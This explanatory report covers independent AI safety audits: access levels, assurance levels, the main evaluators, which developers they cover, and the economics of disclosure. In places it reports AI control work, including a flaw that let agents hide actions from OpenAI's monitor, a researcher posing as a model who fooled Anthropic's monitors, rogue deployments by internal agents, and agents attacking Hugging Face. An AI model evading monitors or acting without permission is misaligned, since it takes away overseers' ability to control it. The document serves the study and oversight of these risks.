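# Independent Evaluators in Voluntary and Mandatory AI Safety Audits

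## What is an independent AI safety audit, and when is it voluntary or mandatory?

In an independent AI safety audit, people from outside an AI company check whether its models and safety practices match what the company says about them, or what a law or standard requires. Like financial auditors, they review confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. Audits of the most capable AI models began only a few years ago. They focus on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Most of the auditors work for small nonprofits and government institutes.

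An audit is voluntary if the developer can legally refuse it, and mandatory if it can't. Outside testing of frontier models has so far been almost entirely voluntary. The distinction isn't always sharp, though, because a company may have publicly promised an audit, or having had one may help it in court or in bidding for a government contract.

### Testing, attacking, verifying and auditing

People use the word "audit" for several different jobs, and an "independent evaluator" is anyone outside the company who does one of them.

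The most common job for independent evaluators is model evaluation, which measures what a model can do or tends to do, usually by giving it tasks and scoring the results. In August 2025, the private evaluator Irregular published details of how it tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how the field should develop, cites this as a case where an evaluator added to the developer's own brief account.

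Red-teamers attack a system to find out where it fails, and don't have to judge the company as a whole. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, looked for flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

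Verification is narrower because the evaluator checks whether a particular claim by the company is true. In October 2026, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

An audit can draw on all of this work, but it has to conclude whether a claim is accurate or a standard has been met. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims that gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. One of their examples is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, test results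 and descriptions of safeguards, and agreed that the risk was very low. The standard can also be the company's own, as in the reviews described in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, where an outsider assesses whether a developer is following the safety framework it has adopted.

Brundage and colleagues count the sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale, but they concede that work at that level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to use the vocabulary of auditing at all, because companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control.

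Two months after her essay, the evaluator Apollo Research set out four claims it would assess at OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, a claim that could be shown to be false. Another, that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, is weaker because it depends on how strong the evaluations are.

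### Who does the checking

In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own product. System cards, the documents on a model's behaviour and risks that developers publish at release, are mostly first-party assessments. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a stake in the outcome, typically as a customer, such as a bank testing a model before buying it. A third-party assessor is supposed to have no stake in the outcome.

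Some cases are harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but as rivals, each was an outside evaluator with a stake in the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names three uses of outside assessors: to confirm a developer's own work, to test the same claims by different methods, and to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A specialist hired for the third purpose may do excellent work without checking any of the company's claims, so counting such specialists as auditors would overstate the extent of oversight.

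Government institutes should be listed separately from other evaluators. The most important two are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). They are independent of the developers, but the state funds them, they often choose risks that fit national priorities, and their governments may later regulate or buy the products they tested. They can also be much larger. Brundage and colleagues put UK AISI at over 100 technical staff, compared with roughly 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, so a combined headcount would mostly reflect the size of UK AISI.

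Testing by a government body can also be voluntary. UK AISI and US CAISI have tested models before release with the developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private bodies under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology. They may well be right, but several of the co-authors work for evaluators that would gain business from this arrangement.

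### From free choice to inspection

In the most voluntary audits, the developer decides whether to invite an outside evaluator, for how long and on what terms. Most outside evaluations that cover more than public products work this way, under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case.

A public pledge to accept outside evaluation is voluntary, but backing out of it is embarrassing. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. If that is correct, OpenAI has let down the people who believed the pledge, but no regulator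 can fine it for missing an audit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Its signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The next category is legal incentives, where the law rewards an audit without requiring one. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may decline to sign, calls for external evaluators to have free access to models that could pose systemic risks. Courts can also create an incentive, since a developer facing a lawsuit could cite a favourable audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. A government can refuse to buy from companies that have not had an audit, but companies that can do without the contract remain free to decline one.

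An audit is mandatory when the law requires a company to undergo it. For example, New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The auditor may still be a private firm that the company chooses and pays. State inspection goes further because government officials carry it out themselves. Food regulators, for example, take random samples along the supply chain, and producers can't choose their inspector.

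A law about auditors does not necessarily require audits. California's SB 813, for example, offers auditors a voluntary state designation, but that designation does not by itself oblige any developer to hire an auditor. A legislature can also order companies to get an audit while saying very little about who is qualified to do it.

### What evaluators can see

How much an evaluator can find depends heavily on the access the company gives them. Casper and colleagues describe types of access using three labels borrowed from software testing and a fourth they added.

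- Black-box access means that the evaluator enters inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer would.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- White-box access opens up the full model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and the ability to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

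The first three are cumulative. The fourth is separate, so a company could hand over many documents but withhold the weights.

Each kind of access makes new tests possible. An evaluator who can only query the model can run question sets and try attacks by hand. White-box access lets them calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, which is far more efficient than guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that a model has but does not normally show. The evaluator also needs the developer's documentation to tell whether its internal tests were badly designed, because none of these other methods will reveal that.

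*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly on the grounds that the answers are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. I would not rely on that guarantee.

 

An audit's findings hold only if the system tested is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker models under heavy load without notifying evaluators. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The first paper sets a minimum standard for audits, and the second shows how little an auditor can see when only that minimum is met.

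Sources apply the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box. Embedded evaluators don't fit neatly into these categories. According to Reuters, METR's six staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no access to the model's architecture.

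### How sure an auditor can be

Confidence in an audit's conclusion depends on the auditor's access, time and methods. Brundage and colleagues combine these factors in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence the conclusion warrants.

| Level | What the auditor has | What the auditor can conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; query access to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Testing turned up no glaring problem in this system | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may be hiding something |
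| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access; safety records; interviews across the company | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | There are no undisclosed major training runs or material misstatements | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
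| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and logs; short-notice inspections; several separate teams | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because up to AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An audit at those lower levels can catch carelessness but will probably miss deliberate deception. A high level also doesn't mean that the company is behaving well, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible.

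The levels address a second kind of mistake, in which an auditor assesses one part of a company correctly but misjudges the company as a whole. An audit might establish that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled while a riskier model runs inside the company with broader permissions. An AAL-1 audit provides little information about anything beyond the system tested.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Engagements do not always fit a single level. The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI lasted three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but the researchers saw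 internal code that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see.

### Five measures of participation

Asking how many evaluators take part is therefore only a start. Five measures give a fuller picture:

- the number of evaluators
- the companies and models they cover
- the risks they examine, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control
- the depth of their access
- their freedom to publish, including findings the company dislikes and the fact that it has removed something

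An audit scheme can do well on access and independence but badly on the range of risks it covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) involved one evaluator and four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. However, the report covered a narrow range of risks because it focused on whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without authorisation.

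The OpenAI pilot gave two evaluators deep access to a single monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) falls between the two on publication. METR could share its main conclusions and say where Anthropic had made cuts, but the cuts removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. By a simple count, the OpenAI pilot still had more evaluators than either the Anthropic assessment or the four-company report.

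## How many evaluators take part in voluntary schemes, and which companies do they cover?

Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on checking frontier AI from the outside. Brundage and colleagues made this rough estimate in January 2026 from public information about the main organisations, including government institutes and nonprofits. Their headcounts for METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI total 136 to 170 people, counting UK AISI's technical staff as 100, though it has more. The rest would have to come from US CAISI, which has far fewer resources than UK AISI, and from smaller private groups.

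### The private evaluators

METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. By 2026 it had around 35, according to Business Insider, as cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's website names 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff, so 35 is about right or slightly low.

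Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception by AI models, is sending a team of six into OpenAI for four months. If Apollo still has the 15 to 20 staff it had in January, that team is 30 to 40 per cent of the organisation. METR's six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff, and METR is also due to carry out two assessments at OpenAI. Adding up engagements would overstate the supply of evaluators, because the same few dozen people work on several of them.

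Most of the other evaluators specialise too. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and Transluce emphasises white-box methods. Redwood Research focuses on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer usually needs several of these groups to examine all its main risks.

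A few organisations are harder to classify. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. thezvi thinks this closely resembles contract work. But Goodfire is not simply a supplier, since it will also publish some of what it learns and reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. It belongs in a count of outsiders with deep access, but might be left out of a strict count of people who check a developer's claims. Faculty, which Anthropic is bringing in as an evaluator, belongs to the consultancy Accenture.

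Evaluators have begun to organise. Eight groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards:

- Transluce
- METR
- RAND
- SecureBio
- the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works
- Princeton HAL
- the Collective Intelligence Project
- Meridian Labs

All eight founding members are in the United States or the United Kingdom. The list does not reliably show which evaluators work inside the companies. Of OpenAI's four assessors, METR and Transluce were founding members, but Apollo Research and Goodfire were not.

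### The government institutes

UK AISI reports annual funding of £66 million, and it publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers do. In 2024, ten members formed an international network of AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In July 2025, all of them except the US announced a joint exercise to test AI agents. The members renamed the network the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

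Institutes in the network don't necessarily get access to new models before release. In the government pre-release tests that Brundage and colleagues cite, UK AISI and US CAISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Which developers let evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest lists of named evaluators. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR (2026) published a review of one section of another Anthropic risk report, on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* mentions an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic and simulates how models might behave if a company used them for its own safety work.

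One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the role of an AI model trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. It adds that the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judged that the same attack would be very difficult for current models, because they do their hard thinking in written text that a monitor can read.

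METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before its release. Under the more extensive agreements of November 2026, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes its developer wants.) Apollo will assess four claims about subversion.

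Google and Meta joined those two companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

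The table below draws on evaluators' publications, company announcements and press reports. It gives a minimum, because developers may have other, unannounced engagements.

| Developer | Named evaluator | What the work covers | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | After release, March 2026 | METR |
| Anthropic | METR | Automated research and development | After release, May 2026 | METR |
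| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons | Review of August 2026 risk report | Reuters |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Early stage, autumn 2026 | Reuters |
| Anthropic | UK AISI | Sabotage of safety research | Simulated internal use | UK AISI |
| OpenAI | METR | Autonomous software work by GPT-5.6 Sol | Before release, June 2026 | METR |
| OpenAI | METR, Redwood Research | Attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face | After the incident, 2026 | Business Standard |
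| OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Whether models behave as intended, and safeguards | Training and internal use, from November 2026 | thezvi |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | METR | Agents operating without permission | Internal use, February to March 2026 | METR |
| Amazon | METR | Pilot risk assessment | Undated | METR |
| Mistral, xAI | None named | Engagement has varied | As of January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues |
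| Chinese developers | None known before release | Little outside assessment | As of January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues |

METR, an organisation of about 35 people, is the only evaluator in the table for Google, Meta and Amazon. If it stopped working with companies, the table would cover only OpenAI and Anthropic.

Only one row describes a conventional test of a particular model before its release. Much of the recent work looks at models in training or inside the company, where an agent can do damage long before any customer uses it. METR thinks this is the right direction. It argues in its progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of one model at its public launch for addressing the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions.

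However, Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that broadening an assessment from a single model to a system, or from a system to a group of interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the results. Her objection about measurement and METR's argument about where to look are probably both right. A company-wide assessment can cover models that nobody outside the company has heard of, but other researchers will find its conclusions harder to reproduce than a score on fixed tasks.

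Coverage is also uneven across risks. Evaluators who receive non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover social harms as well, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm, but neither is the stated subject of any engagement in the table. They also knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Ordinary information security is better covered because some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors, but those auditors have much less experience with AI-specific problems such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

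### The thinly covered developers

Google DeepMind's position in the table partly reflects what it discloses. Its publications often mention outside assessments but don't typically name who carried them out, so the company may well use more evaluators than the table shows. Outsiders usually can't tell how rigorous those assessments were or whether the assessors are free to discuss them.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, Meta, Mistral and xAI had a more variable record than OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has since moved closer to those two by taking part in METR's report. The table lists nothing comparable for Mistral or xAI.

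The largest gap in coverage is among Chinese developers. Shanghai AI Lab mentions third-party auditing in its risk framework, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before release. American and British evaluators couldn't close this gap just by hiring more staff. Chinese rules can require a government security assessment before important data leaves the country, and US restrictions can block transactions that give certain foreign countries access to AI data and technology. Other obstacles are language and the reluctance of rival governments to let each other's experts in.

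Outsiders can cover more companies if they accept less access. Projects such as AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index grade developers on their published safety frameworks, mostly without confidential information. Researchers can also test any publicly available model. Neither method helps much with a model that a company withholds from the public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and was adding another 150 organisations. An evaluator outside that group could learn about Mythos only from other people's accounts.

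### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

More companies have made voluntary safety commitments than have given evaluators access to their models. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports that seven major AI companies made commitments to the White House in 2023 on safety, information sharing and transparency. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists eight more that joined in a second round: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Companies made further pledges at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. By August 2024, 16 companies had joined the White House commitments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That month two of the 16, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner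 of US CAISI, access to major new models before and after their public release. Its British counterpart had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside assessor, and a board committee that oversees the arrangement. For the third layer, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).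 The assessor is to judge whether the company's controls and its systems for spotting problems work as they should, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

A company could keep that promise with a single evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a testing method. The assessments cover the company's controls, which is narrower than covering everything its models might do. The evaluator reports to the board committee, and the clause on evaluators does not require publication. If xAI hired one firm under a confidential contract, it could honour the accord and still have an empty row in the table.

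The companies that signed the accord are not exactly the ones that work with evaluators. Four of the six signatories had given METR access to their internal models months earlier, so the accord has the most room to add coverage at the other two, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, yet Amazon has worked with METR. The accord may still have had some effect at companies that were already cooperating. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, a claim thezvi considered plausible.

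### Evaluations that nobody can count

The share of frontier models that independent evaluators have tested would be a better measure than a list of names, but public records don't provide a reliable figure. Brundage and colleagues describe the scale of outside assessment as "voluntary participation by few developers" and give no percentage. Where they lacked published sources, they relied on their own experience in the field. That is reasonable for a young industry, and many of them have seen contracts and tests that others haven't, but readers can't fully check the result.

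Many system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about what they did. Brundage and colleagues also cite analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting has declined over time. A researcher who counted the evaluators named in system cards each year could therefore mistake a change in disclosure for a change in participation.

Confidential contracts keep some evaluations entirely out of public view. Even METR's public account of GPT-5.6 Sol was published under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve the post. Evaluations without such approval may leave no public record, so their number is unknown.

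The total number of models, which is needed to calculate the share that evaluators test, is also uncertain. Companies use some systems internally without releasing them, and they often alter released ones. A developer can train a model further, or change how several copies of it work together, without giving evaluators early access to the new version.

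## Why do companies and evaluators join voluntary schemes or stay out?

In theory, a company with good safety practices should want an outside audit, because customers will suspect the worst of any company that refuses one. Two economists published versions of this argument in 1981. If it held for AI, almost every developer would eventually join a voluntary scheme, and there would be little need to make audits mandatory.

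### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, while buyers know only that it holds between zero and 100. The seller may be vague on the label but can't lie. If the seller writes "at least six", buyers will conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by writing "at least seven". They will assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, even if it is low and the seller has no competitors.

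In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

The best company discloses first to stand out from the rest. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

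Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs money. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, reports that only companies above a certain quality will then disclose. A simple example shows where that threshold lies. Suppose that companies' quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that buyers will pay an audited company exactly q. An audit costs c, in the same units. Buyers can't tell the unaudited companies apart, so they pay each one the group's average quality.

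Say c is 0.1 and nobody has had an audit yet. Buyers pay every company 0.5, so an audit is worthwhile for any company with q above 0.6. Once those companies leave the unaudited group, its average falls to 0.3, and an audit becomes worthwhile for companies above 0.4. The average then falls to 0.2, which draws in companies above 0.3. This continues until the threshold settles at 0.2. In general, if every company below a threshold t stays out, the unaudited average is t/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

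t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

| Cost of an audit (c) | Who chooses an audit | Participation | Average quality of those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone except the very worst | Practically 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | Companies above 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Companies above 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | Nobody | 0% | 0.5 |

Participation is sensitive to cost, and each increase of 0.01 drives away two per cent of companies. The companies that stay out are always the worst ones, which the public would most want someone to examine.

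The same theory also provides an argument against mandatory disclosure. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result by Jovanovic that if companies stay silent only because of the cost, forcing them to disclose wastes resources. With c at 0.1, a law would make the bottom 20 per cent pay for audits that tell buyers little, because buyers already assume those companies are poor and set the price they will pay accordingly. However, this argument assumes that a bad product can hurt only its buyers.

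### Where the argument fails for AI

That assumption is the least realistic one for frontier AI. A business buying a coding assistant cares whether the code works. It has much less reason to pay extra for evidence that the model won't help a stranger make a pathogen or break into another company's servers, because someone else would suffer the damage.

The example can include this by letting buyers pay for only a share s of a company's quality, which raises the threshold to 2c/s. If c is 0.1 and buyers pay for half of the quality, participation falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If they pay for a fifth, no company volunteers, although the audit costs the same and the information is just as valuable to society.

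Grossman's seller also knows how many apples he is selling, whereas frontier developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are, which Brundage and colleagues list as one reason to bring in outsiders. A developer that expects a clean result may get an alarming one and then have to decide whether to delay a product.

Safety claims are also harder to check than the number of apples in a box. Grossman limits his first model to claims that are easy to communicate and verify, which excludes claims such as a doctor's "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". "Our model is safe" is much closer to the doctor's claim than to a count of apples.

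Buyers also have to notice when a company stays silent and draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple experimental game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the receiving players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Dranove and Jin give examples from ordinary markets, such as restaurants that did not disclose their hygiene reports until regulators intervened. Buyers of AI have a harder task than diners because confidential contracts can hide that an evaluation took place, so they may be unable to distinguish a company that refused an audit from one that had an audit and hid it.

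The small number of frontier developers creates further reasons to stay quiet. Dranove and Jin describe models in which two dominant sellers keep silent, even when disclosure is free, because easy comparison would force their prices down. Bad news about one product can also reduce demand for all similar products, which helps explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful. A company that would do well today may also fear that customers will expect another disclosure next year, when it might do worse. AI developers have particular reason to worry about this because each new model can bring new dangers.

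The auditor's fee is probably a small part of the burden an audit places on a company. The sum OpenAI reportedly offered for Goodfire would pay for thousands of basic audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues guess. Staff time, delays, the risk of leaks and the chance of an embarrassing finding are likely to matter more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues add that a careful developer takes on these burdens while a careless rival can make similar safety claims without them.

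The absence of xAI and Mistral from the list of companies with named evaluators is only weak evidence that their models are worse, because they may face higher costs or less pressure.

### What draws companies in

An audit can also benefit a company in ways unrelated to what buyers pay for quality. In the example, a benefit worth b reduces the net cost of the audit to c − b, so the threshold falls to 2(c − b). If c is 0.3 and b is 0.1, participation rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Developers might get such a benefit from several sources, but the evidence for most of them is limited.

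Incidents clearly had some effect on companies' decisions to join in 2026. OpenAI signed its November agreements after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and public pressure probably made it sign sooner. But the attack can't explain every decision, because the four developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report had opened their internal models to outside evaluators before it happened.

Pressure also fades. At the White House in July 2023, companies promised, among other things, to encourage outsiders to look for and report flaws. Nearly a year later, most had not kept that promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. In other industries, the lasting response to a disaster has often been a law. Brundage and colleagues give the example of US drug approval, which became mandatory after the medicine sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937.

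Business customers are a steadier source of demand. Few of them can test a frontier model properly, so a shared audit would save each of them the trouble. Electrical goods offer a good precedent. In 1894 an association of American fire insurers set up a bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical devices for a fee. Dranove and Jin say that this let makers of good products set themselves apart. Buyers and their insurers had good reason to care, because a faulty appliance could burn down the buyer's own building. Business demand for AI audits should likewise be strongest for failures that hurt the customer, such as leaked data or deleted files. It also gives little leverage over developers that don't put selling to businesses first, and Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as an example.

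Insurers could make customers care more about audits. Some have begun excluding AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell cover designed for it. Brundage and colleagues cite an underwriting standard proposed by AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. The discount would go to the developer's customers, so it would give the developer a reason to be audited only if enough of them began asking for audits.

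This is mostly a prediction, and two of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC. Uncertainty about what existing policies cover also weakens the incentive, since a business that thinks its general policy already covers AI has little reason to look for a better deal. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' pending requests for exclusions. Even then, they expect insurance to work best for operational failures in the use of AI. The risks of developing frontier models, which worry METR and Apollo most, are much harder to price.

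Government procurement could encourage developers to accept audits more directly. A health or defence department could refuse to buy any model without an audit of a given depth by an accredited auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, and a policy paper described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* recommends that governments prioritise systems that outsiders have evaluated. These are proposals, so they don't show how many developers would accept such conditions.

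Expected regulation is probably a stronger motive at the moment. On 4 June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a discussion draft under which US CAISI would license private organisations to check frontier models for catastrophic risk. The following week, Anthropic published a policy framework stating that "self-assessment is not enough". OpenAI had also published a blueprint that included outside auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents these events as a convergence on independent verification.

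Fathom promotes that model, and its evidence for convergence is uneven. It includes Google DeepMind because an executive spoke in favour of a flexible, "standards-based approach" on a podcast, which falls well short of committing to outside audits. The differences between the other two companies are more informative. By Fathom's account, Anthropic wants licensed evaluators, pooled funding and a government that can block a dangerous model, while OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditor and give the government only an advisory role. Both accept some outside checking, but each has reason to show early that its preferred version works. As Brundage and colleagues note, early norms on access and disclosure can shape what later rules can realistically require.

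States are also trying out incentives for companies to join. In May 2026 Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and companies that take part earn a signal they can show to the market. An audit may also help a company in court, though how much depends on the law, as with California's SB 813. Fathom, which promotes voluntary verification, thinks market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance are enough incentive where the risk is ordinary harm to people and property. For catastrophic risks, it says the stakes are too high to leave participation optional.

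### What evaluators gain and risk

Evaluators probably join mainly for what they can learn. METR's researchers have studied internal models and monitoring systems that the public cannot access. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them and spread good methods from one to another. Early access lets it find a problem before millions of people use the model, which matters to nonprofits founded to reduce risks from AI.

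Money matters too, especially for individuals. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, to help with audits, partly because they would benefit from the income and experience. But an evaluation organisation that takes income from developers becomes dependent on the companies it examines.

Evaluators often have only a few weeks to do their work, as in the OpenAI pilot and METR's four-company report. Developers can also influence the timing and scope of that work. An evaluator may therefore have to endorse a conclusion about an entire company after seeing a small part of it.

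An evaluator whose conclusion is wrong, or merely unwelcome, could be sued. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who reports a problem in good faith and is then sued by the developer because its share price fell. Auditors have far less money than developers or insurers, and a single claim could be many times larger than the audit fee. They might sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent view would be most valuable. But if auditors were protected from every claim, people harmed by a model that had passed its audit might find that neither the developer nor the auditor was liable.

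Researchers who test models without an invitation face other risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited much of this work. A researcher who got a model to produce hate speech broke these terms even if the purpose was to report the flaw.

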